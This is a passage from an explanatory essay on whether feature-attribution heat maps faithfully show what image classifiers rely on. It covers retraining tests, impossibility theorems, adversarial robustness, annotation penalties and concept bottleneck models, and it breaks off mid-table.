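A more direct check is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the network gets worse. But the network was not trained on images with missing pixels, so it may fail for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) therefore removes the same share of pixels from every training and test image and trains new networks on the result.

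Training a network on the altered images made a large difference. A ResNet-50 network scored 76.68% on intact ImageNet photographs. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the same network scored 0.5%, but another trained on such images scored 63.53%.

One study compared 18 versions of the attribution methods on ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad reduced accuracy far more than random removal did on all three datasets.

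The test does not establish that gradients are worse than guessing, because its results may depend on how the removed pixels are arranged. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can often fill in scattered holes, but not a hole the size of a dog. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. A CIFAR-10 comparison in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also suggests that smoothness matters. Accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone when a version of SHAP or integrated gradients chose them, and smoothing a different method's maps improved its result.

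The test also evaluates a new network, which can use information that the original one ignored. If someone deleted half of the 10,000 weak features in the example and retrained, the sum of the remaining 5,000 would still give the right answer 92.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% before. The original classifier relied on every deleted feature, but the remaining ones can largely replace them. No ranking of the weak features could beat a random one here either, because they all matter equally.

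### Fifty pixels that are enough for a network

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the pixels a network most needs to classify an image. They masked each CIFAR-10 photograph one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% of the pixels, about 50, remained.

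| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Whole photograph | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | – |

The networks were on average slightly more confident about the 50 pixels than about the whole photograph. Only four people took part, each looking at the same 100 photographs, but the gap is far too wide for the small sample to explain. Unlike adversarial perturbations, these pixels come from the original photographs. A person can see each one clearly without recognizing the pattern that leads a network to answer "ship".

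On ImageNet, a network needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to be 90% confident. For a picture of a pizza, those pixels were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A person could understand those clues and would probably want to know about them.

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks scored about as well as networks trained on whole photographs, which the researchers take as proof that the pixels contain real statistical signals. But the selection started from a trained network's answer, so the choice of pixels may itself reveal that answer. ResNet20 networks trained this way scored 92.49%, almost exactly the original network's accuracy, as one would expect if the selection had revealed its answers. Also, when other networks trained on whole photographs were given the pixels chosen for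 one ResNet18, they labelled only 26% to 29% of the images correctly.

The experiment is stronger evidence about the particular network. It shows that a pattern meaningless to people can be enough for a confident answer, but not that the network ignores the rest of a whole photograph. Like the MIT group, Carter and colleagues conclude that a method designed to give sensible-looking maps would mislead people. They also found that averaging several networks, or hiding a random 20% of pixels during both training and testing, made networks need more pixels, and that larger sets of pixels were easier for people to recognise.

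### One function added to every logit

The gradient map has a flaw that follows from a few lines of algebra, set out by Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Before a classifier gives probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The probability of class i is

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

where f_i is its logit. Now add the same function g(x) to every logit:

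exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = exp(g) · exp(f_i) / (exp(g) · Σ_j exp(f_j)) = p_i

The factor exp(g) cancels, so every probability stays the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g, and g can be any function. If g is 1,000 times the brightness of the top-left corner, the corner will be highlighted in the map for every class, even though g has no effect on any answer.

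*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) presents an altered copy of the image classifier VGG19 whose heat maps, when computed from logits, highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed. Heat maps computed from the model's probabilities were unaffected by the alteration.

Using probabilities or the training loss is therefore an easy way to avoid this particular trick, but Srinivas and Fleuret note that much research uses logits. Nobody adds such a function in ordinary training, but the usual loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't prevent a model from learning one.

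It is harder to explain why gradient maps of ordinary networks look sensible when they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. The gradient would then show how to make the picture a more typical dog, which isn't necessarily what the network uses to tell dogs from cats. To test this, they trained a network to match the distribution of real images more closely. Its gradient maps improved, while its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a gradient map that looks like a dog is poor evidence that the network decides the way a person would.

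### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that attribution methods that are both complete and linear cannot be relied on to answer simple questions about a network, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline.
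- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which researchers have often regarded as an advantage. But the properties don't ensure that an attribution shows how a small change in the input would affect the output, even in a model with a single feature. Suppose an app rates a night's sleep by its length. The rating rises from 40 points at four hours to a peak of 90 at eight, then falls to 75 at nine and 40 at eleven. With four hours as the baseline, completeness makes the attribution equal to the difference between two ratings, which doesn't give the slope of the curve at either point. Nine hours gets an attribution of 75 − 40 = +35, although sleeping longer would lower the rating. Eleven hours gets 0, although sleeping an hour less would raise it.

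The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave differently near the input than further away. Networks built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, easily meet the second condition.

Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any attribution score, some model in the class has both. A rising model and a falling one can therefore share the same score, and no rule based on the score can tell them apart:

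specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule correctly identifies every rising model at least 80% of the time, it correctly identifies some falling model at most 20% of the time, so in the worst case it does no better than answering "rising" at random 80% of the time.

This result concerns the worst model in the class, and attributions may be more reliable for a network someone has actually trained. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a simple family of random curves, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections, then tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad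 and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) were sometimes much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

The image result may matter less than it appears to, because it concerns single pixels, each changed by up to 10% of its range. People usually want to know whether the network uses a larger feature, such as the ears.

The theorems leave several things possible. The gradient always gives the right answer for small enough changes, as long as the model is smooth at that point, and all the methods are right about linear models. A user can also skip attribution, change the input and run the model again. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, n random trials detect an effect of size ε within a range δ with probability

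1 − (1 − 2ε/(L · δ))^n

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five trials are enough to detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

Training a network so that its output can't change too steeply makes direct testing practical, but it doesn't make SHAP or integrated gradients reliable, because the theorem still holds for such networks. To make those methods reliable, training would have to limit what the network can do far from the input as well as near it.

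### Evaluations in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how to score an attribution method. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that three common criteria conflict. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls without the highlighted features, sufficiency measures how well those features alone preserve it, and infidelity measures how badly the attribution scores predict changes in the output.

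The cat classifier shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Given only the ears of a typical cat, it assigns "cat" a probability of 95%, so a map that highlights only the ears does well on sufficiency. With the ears removed, the probability is still 99.97%, so the same map fails on comprehensiveness.

Some checks are also too easy for certain methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers sometimes measure faithfulness by checking whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Complete methods pass this check automatically, because their scores add up to that change by definition.

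*HiLRP* (2026) compares 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and reports that no existing method was reliable on every family of vision transformers, a newer kind of network that uses self-attention. Faithfulness Correlation, a popular measure, gave results no different from noise wherever the researchers could calculate it. The researchers propose a rival method, so they have an interest in finding fault with the others, but the measure's failure would be a problem for any method.

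Attribution methods can also score a network's internal features instead of pixels. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the scores of 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder with the effect of changing each feature inside the model. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with its direction, meaning which way the feature pushed the output. The weights of a simple linear probe had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction.

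Guide Labs argue that the usual attribution methods have problems that training could fix. Gradients describe tiny changes, while people ask about larger ones, such as deleting a word. Methods that delete the word test the model on inputs unlike any it saw in training. Guide Labs therefore count an attribution as faithful only if the model's training included the kind of change it describes. Hooker and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 0.5% to 63.53% after retraining, which is good evidence that training on such changes matters.

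### When is a partly faithful explanation good enough?

In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, the reader jklaise asked whether an explanation would still be worthwhile if it were unfaithful 10% of the time. The reader thought that classifiers probably relied mostly on robust features, so an explanation that left out the others might lose little. Ilyas replied that the experiments could not show which kind of feature mattered more when a classifier had both. Another reader said that people explain many things they understand with less than 90% accuracy.

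The reply is fair, but it matters which cases an explanation gets wrong. Suppose someone explains the cat classifier by saying that it goes by the ears. This explanation predicts the classifier's answer about 95% of the time overall, but when the ears are misleading, it predicts the wrong answer about 90% of the time. People would be most likely to want an explanation for those animals.

A partly faithful explanation works well for finding things to check. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that relied on the rulers in photographs of skin, which dermatologists had included when they already suspected cancer. If a heat map highlights a ruler, a developer can remove the ruler and see whether the answer changes. Checking a false lead takes a few minutes. Heat maps also helped the ophthalmologists who learned to tell male from female retinas. Nobody had shown that those maps were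 fully faithful, but the researchers could test the suggested differences on real eyes.

Feature attributions are poor evidence that a model does not use a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. Their proof covers features that vary over a continuous range, so it may not apply to requirements that a trial either keeps or drops. Even if it doesn't, a Shapley value is an average, so a requirement that helps in some combinations and harms in others can score zero. For the same reason, a Shapley value near zero for race does not rule out that a hiring model uses it.

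Acting on a single explanation is also risky. If a bank tells rejected applicants which change would get them a loan, and one explanation in ten is wrong, some will spend a year paying off a debt that doesn't affect the decision. Applicants can't tell whether their explanation is wrong, but the bank can check by running the model again with the debt paid off before it gives the advice.

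## Does training for robustness make explanations trustworthy?

Most of the tests that attribution methods failed used networks trained in the standard way. If the MIT group is right, explanations should improve when adversarial training makes a network stop relying on non-robust features. Researchers have checked this mainly with the input gradient. The gradients of robust networks look much better to people, but a gradient can look right without showing what the network relies on.

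### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training puts one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. In practice the software cannot find the worst changes or the best weights exactly, so it alternates between the two searches. It first holds the weights fixed and improves the change in small steps, each time moving δ along the gradient of the loss and shrinking it if it has outgrown the budget. It then holds the changes fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. After that the search starts again, because a change that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

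Tsipras and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to build an invariance into a network. People do not change their minds about a photograph when its pixels change slightly, and adversarial training pushes the network to behave the same way. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a human preference on the network.

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny changes to its input, but doesn't specify which features it should rely on. A network that recognises ships by the water around them could still do so after adversarial training, since tiny changes may not erase the water any more easily than the hull.

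Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) proposed a cheaper relative of adversarial training. For a tiny change δ, the loss rises by about δ · ∇L, where ∇L is the input gradient of the loss. The worst change of size ε points straight along that gradient, so

max over δ of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖∇L(x)‖

A network with small gradients is therefore hard to fool with small changes. Training can penalise the size of the gradient directly, without searching for a change:

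E[ L(x) + λ · ‖∇L(x)‖² ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that this defended networks against several simple attacks and made their gradient maps easier to read.

The approximation fails for larger changes. On CIFAR-10, Noack and colleagues compared adversarial training with a similar penalty on the gradients of every class score. The two networks had similar accuracy on unaltered photographs, at 76.04% and 78.93%. When an attack could change a photograph by at most 0.31, the adversarially trained network scored 67.57% and the penalised one 61.41%. When the limit was 1.25, the adversarially trained network scored 58.29% and the penalised one 8.35%.

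### Gradients that look like objects

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks match what people see in a picture much more closely than those of standard networks, which look mostly like noise. Researchers now call gradients that match human perception "perceptually aligned gradients".

Repeatedly changing a photograph to raise a standard network's score for "cat" usually produces a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained network the photograph starts to look like a cat. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the input, so the effect does not depend on adversarial training in particular.

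Ilyas and colleagues proved a theorem about such gradients for their model with two normal distributions, centred at μ and −μ. The direction from one centre to the other is the change that turns a typical dog into a typical cat, so a readable gradient should point that way. Each coordinate of the classifier's actual gradient is the same coordinate of μ divided by the variance of the data along it, so measurements that vary little get more weight.

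Suppose that cats average 1 on a first measurement and 0.1 on a second, while dogs average −1 and −0.1. The measurements have variances of 1 and 0.01. Cats and dogs differ mostly in the first measurement, and the line between their averages runs along (1, 0.1). But the gradient runs along (1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10), which is almost entirely in the second measurement. The angle between the two directions is 79 degrees.

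Adversarial training finds the same centres but replaces each variance v with a larger one:

robust variance = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

Here λ is large when the adversary's budget is small. If λ is 10, the variances become 1.19 and 0.14, the gradient runs along (0.84, 0.73), and the angle falls to 35 degrees.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which is the largest angle that can occur over all possible positions of the centres. This angle is smaller for the robust classifier than for the standard one. With the variances in this example, it falls from 79 to 53 degrees. If the centres differ in only one of the two measurements, training for robustness brings no improvement, because both gradients already point the right way.

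Both classifiers in this model are linear, so both gradients are perfectly faithful. The robust classifier's gradient is easier to read because that classifier relies on different features. The MIT group asked for this kind of improvement, which differs from tidying the heat map of an unchanged network. But in a deep network, a gradient only describes how the output responds to tiny changes to one image, so its faithfulness needs testing.

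### Does the gradient show what the network uses?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient. They made one copy of the dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept only the bottom-ranked ones, with everything else blank. They then trained new networks on each copy and calculated

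score = accuracy with the top k% of pixels − accuracy with the bottom k%

for values of k from 5 upwards. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels the gradient marks as least important are better for predicting the label than those it marks as most important.

Standard ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40. Adversarially trained ResNets did reasonably well on both. On photographs of house numbers, a simpler network had positive scores even after standard training, but the robust versions scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher when k was 10. On all four datasets tested, training with a larger budget widened the gap between the top and bottom pixels.

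Comparing the two ends of the same map improves on the test by Hooker and colleagues, which removed only the top pixels. But both tests have two weaknesses. They rely on new networks, and their results may depend on how the pixels are arranged.

Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both labels. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and their answers almost never changed when the researchers blanked out the square, so both relied on the digit.

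The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call this error "feature leakage", because the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. For example, the input might have ten blocks, with the signal always in one of the first five. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a best classifier whose gradient has the same size on all five of those blocks and is zero on the other five. The gradient therefore doesn't show which of the five blocks contains the signal in a given input. In an experiment with ten numbers in place of the blocks, the gradients of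 standard networks behaved as the theorem describes, while those of adversarially trained networks picked out the number that carried the signal.

A standard network's gradient can correctly describe its sensitivity without explaining a particular decision. Suppose a program checks whether a form has a signature, which may be at the top or the bottom. Ink in either place would change the program's score, so a gradient map that marks both accurately shows its sensitivity. But someone who asks why the program accepted a particular form wants to know where it found the signature. For that question, the evidence from the planted digits favours robust networks, but it comes from very simple images, and Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses the leakage.

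### Why the gradients align

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on which changes to a photograph are realistic. Some small changes to a picture of a dog produce another plausible picture, such as the same dog with its head slightly turned, but most just add something like television static. The set of plausible pictures is called the data manifold, and any gradient can be split into a part that stays on it and a part that leads off it.

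Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise,

response to off-manifold noise / response to all noise = ‖off-manifold part of gradient‖² / ‖gradient‖²

where the response is the average squared change in the output. A network that ignores unrealistic changes therefore has a gradient made up almost entirely of realistic ones.

Robust training may suppress unrealistic changes first, even though it does not target them. A gradient penalty applies equally to the realistic and unrealistic parts of the gradient. Shrinking the realistic part raises the training loss because the network needs that part to tell the classes apart, while the unrealistic part can shrink without raising the loss. Srinivas and colleagues present this as an argument, not a proof.

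Their experiments were consistent with this. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training at increasing strengths. At first, the networks became less sensitive to unrealistic changes, while their response to realistic ones stayed about the same. With stronger training, they became less sensitive to realistic changes as well, and accuracy fell steeply. The researchers also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which learns what real images look like. The two were most similar at intermediate training strengths, so the most robust network did not have the most readable gradients.

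Part of the explanation is hard to reconcile with the MIT group's argument. Srinivas and colleagues show that the gradient of an ideally accurate classifier highlights only the parts of an image that carry information about the label, and they hypothesise that such gradients are the ones that look right to people. But in the earlier task with 10,000 weak features, the most accurate classifier's gradient is mostly a haze that nobody can read, even though it carries information about the label. The hypothesis holds only if people can recognise the informative parts of real photographs, which the MIT group disputes. The comparison with a diffusion model cannot settle this, because that model worked on photographs with added noise, which may have hidden faint patterns.

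Even a perfectly aligned gradient may be of little use. Srinivas and colleagues point out that if every part of the image, including the background, helps predict the label, the ideal gradient highlights everything.

### Training for readable gradients

If robustness produces readable gradients, training for readable gradients might also produce robustness. Noack and colleagues tested this by adding two terms to the usual loss:

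loss − λ₁ · cos(gradient, target map) + λ₂ · ‖gradient‖

The first new term rewards the network when its gradient points in the same direction as a target map. The second keeps the gradient small. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network, and the researchers cleaned them up by applying SmoothGrad and removing small values.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

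| Training | Unaltered photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial | 76.04% | 38.4% |
| Target maps from a robust network, strong penalty | 78.97% | 18.78% |
| Target maps from a robust network, weak penalty | 85.69% | 14.25% |
| The same maps with their pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 1.87% |
| Target maps from a standard network | 84.39% | 1.84% |
| Small gradients only | 85.41% | 2.51% |

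The last four rows are the most informative because those networks were about equally accurate on unaltered photographs. Small gradients alone and shuffled maps both provided little protection against this attack, so the protection depended on the content of the maps.

The gain in robustness also means that the training changed the network's answers, not only its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function to every class score changes the gradients but none of the answers. A network could in principle have matched the target maps that way, but it would have stayed as easy to fool as before.

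But the maps came from a robust network, so they may have passed on some of its robustness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) avoided this problem by taking its target gradients from a diffusion model. A ResNet-18 trained to match them scored 78.56% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 23.97% under an attack of the same size. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 82.49% and 37.59%. When the attack was instead limited to an overall change of 0.5, the two scored almost the same, at 55.39% and 56.57%. Readable gradients therefore bring robustness even without a robust teacher.

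The link between robustness and useful explanations is weaker. Ganz and colleagues also tried a much cruder target. They picked one arbitrary training photograph for each class and trained the gradient for that class to point towards it. This network scored 46.63% under the attack with a budget of 0.5, where a standard network scored zero. A gradient that always points towards the same photograph of a cat may be recognisable, but it explains very little about why the network called a particular picture a cat.

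### What robust networks still ignore

A gradient shows which changes a network responds to, but an explanation can also mislead by leaving out what the network ignores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for images that a network treats as the same but people do not. They made these images, which they call model metamers, by adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a real photograph at a chosen stage of the network. If the match is at a late stage, the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph.

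People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For standard networks, people's accuracy fell nearly to chance on metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and five networks trained on larger datasets.

Adversarial training made the metamers significantly easier to recognise in every image network that Feather and colleagues tried. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But metamers from late stages never became as recognisable as real photographs, and people could classify some badly distorted images correctly because they had only 16 categories to choose from. Networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results.

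Greater robustness did not reliably bring further improvement either. Across 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of the network AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images, and people recognised its metamers much more often than the other's.

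This seriously limits what a doctor can learn from a readable gradient. Suppose a robust network labels a scan "malignant" and its gradient neatly outlines the tumour. The outline is a good sign, but the network might give the same label to an image in which no doctor would see a tumour, or even a body, and the gradient of the real scan would not reveal that.

Robustness is also specific to the kind and size of changes used in training. Ganz and colleagues report that a network trained against changes with an overall size of up to 0.5 kept 60.82% accuracy under such attacks. When the attack could instead change every pixel value by up to 8/255, accuracy was 19.63%. Part of that drop reflects the second attack's larger overall size. Even with the original kind of attack, doubling the limit to 1 lowered accuracy to 18.81%. The network can still use features that changes just beyond the training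 limit would alter, whether or not people can perceive those features.

### The price

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and Ganz and colleagues' results show how much the drop varies. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s.

| Photographs | Standard training | Adversarial, overall change up to 0.5 | Adversarial, limit on each pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 93.61% | 86.79% | 82.49% |
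| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 74.36% | 58.05% | 52.92% |
| STL, 10 classes, only 5,000 training images | 82.60% | 54.99% | 54.90% |

A loss of 7 percentage points may be acceptable for a phone's photo album, but 28 points would rule the method out for most purposes.

The training also takes longer because it repeats the search for the worst change at every update. Noack and colleagues used seven search steps per image for CIFAR-10. Each step requires a pass forwards and backwards through the network, so every update takes about eight times as much computation as in standard training. For handwritten digits they used 40 steps, so every update takes about 41 times as much.

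More data can recover some of the lost accuracy but not all. Tsipras and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that robust training needs more examples, which fits the poor results on STL. But in their own experiments, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were very few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, and lowered it only as the dataset grew. The trade-off they proved for their artificial task would also remain with unlimited data.

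However, some of the loss comes from the training method. When Ganz and colleagues added their readable-gradient term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 83.04% to 84.59%, and accuracy under attack rose from 43.54% to 45.78%. With a vision transformer trained from scratch, matching the diffusion model's gradients gave 85.75% accuracy on unaltered photographs, compared with 80.51% for standard training and at most 72.81% for adversarial training. The extra constraint probably helped because a transformer overfits easily on a dataset this small, so the advantage might disappear with more data.

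Someone who wants readable gradients and does not expect an attack may also be able to give up less accuracy. Ganz and colleagues cite earlier work that found aligned gradients in networks trained to resist only small perturbations, and Srinivas and colleagues found the best alignment before accuracy began to fall steeply.

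## Can a classifier be made to reason in terms people understand?

Adversarial training makes a network ignore tiny changes to an image. Other methods specify more directly what the network should use. People can mark the parts of an image that should not matter, name the properties that should matter, have the network compare the image with examples, or supply their own judgements for it to imitate.

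### Marking what should not matter

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to help hospitals prioritise pneumonia patients. It learned from past records that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had received better care. This pattern is easy to understand, yet a model that relied on it would put patients at risk.

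Ross and colleagues let a person mark parts of each input as irrelevant, then penalise the network for being sensitive to them:

loss = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk · log(p_nk) + λ₁ · Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log(p_nk))² + λ₂ · Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where p_nk is the probability the network assigns to class k for input n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if someone has marked pixel d of input n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term grows when a tiny change to a marked pixel would affect the log-probabilities. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small. The method doesn't reward large gradients on relevant pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

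To test the penalty, the researchers added a grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. Its shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A standard network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares for the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same kind of network reaches on ordinary digits.

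In another test, two rules predicted the label of small coloured images equally well, and standard training always learned the one based on the corner pixels. Penalising the network for using the corners made it learn the other rule. Marking the corners on 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, was enough if every training step included some of those images.

However, the penalty applies only at the training images. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves, for a simple family of models, that an irrelevant feature can affect the output even if its gradient is zero at every training point. Making the model very smooth prevents this but may also weaken its response to relevant features.

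Heo and colleagues instead used adversarial training, with the adversary limited to the marked region:

L(x, y) + α · max over δ of L(x + m · δ, y)

where m is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest. The adversary can then alter the tray behind a leaf but not the leaf itself.

Their method has trouble with large regions marked as irrelevant. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues show that a linear model trained on random changes to the irrelevant features still gives those features D/(D + K) of the total weight. If K is 10, ten irrelevant features get half of the weight, and 1,000 get 99%.

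The two methods fail in different ways, so the researchers combined them. The table shows each network's accuracy on the group of test images it classified least accurately.

| Training | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Adversarial, marked region only | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

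The digit test was harder than the original because the decoy filled half of the image and could be on either side. Average accuracy was 72.5% with the gradient penalty alone and 96.9% with the combination.

The table doesn't show that the skin classifier missed more cancers when trained with the gradient penalty. Half of the photographs of harmless lesions contained a coloured patch, which standard networks used as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The combined method's accuracy on cancers was 70.4%. A clinic might prefer the standard network's false alarms to the extra missed cancers.

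Marks also limit which parts of an image a network relies on, but not which features it uses within them. In *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, KC and Zhang (2021) penalised gradients by different amounts inside and outside a box around each bird. The network both named the right species and produced a gradient map that picked out roughly the right box for 34.3% of the photographs, compared with 23.6% after standard training. Even with a perfect score, the network might still be using a pattern in the feathers that is too faint for people to see, so nobody could mark it as irrelevant.

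### Predicting named concepts first

A more ambitious approach makes the network describe the image in words before it answers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) splits a classifier into two steps. The first, g, predicts concepts that people have named, such as "black wings". The second, f, predicts the label from the concept scores alone, so the model's output for an image x is f(g(x)).

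Independent training teaches the second step using the true concept values. Sequential training uses the scores from a finished first step. Joint training adjusts both steps at once to minimise

label loss + λ · Σ concept losses

The researchers used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. For comparison, they trained a standard network and fitted a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concepts from the network's internal activity.

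| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |

The joint model lost only 2.4 percentage points. Another task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. There the joint model was slightly better than the standard one, with a typical error of 0.418 compared with 0.441. That task suits the method unusually well, because radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade.

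A person can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes. For example, a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set that concept to "absent". In simulations by Koh and colleagues, which assumed that corrections were never wrong, correcting two concepts lowered the typical error on the X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Identifying birds took more corrections, partly because they chose the concepts at random. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a better choice of concepts could reduce the error more than tenfold for the same number of corrections.

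The concepts also made the models less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one kind of scene for training and a different kind for testing. The standard network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training and no single background predicts it well.

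### A hidden signal in a concept score

The second step receives only concept scores, but those scores can contain more than their names suggest. Researchers call this leakage.

Consider an invented model with two concepts, "black wings" (B) and "yellow belly" (Y), and three species: the goldfinch, the American crow and the fish crow. All three have black wings, and most people can't tell the crows apart. Each concept has a raw score, which is positive if the model considers the concept present. The second step calculates

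goldfinch = 10 · Y

American crow = 5 · (B − 3.5)

fish crow = −5 · (B − 3.5)

and answers with the highest total. The percentages in the table are the same concept scores expressed as probabilities.

| Photograph | Black wings | Yellow belly | Goldfinch total | American crow total | Fish crow total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
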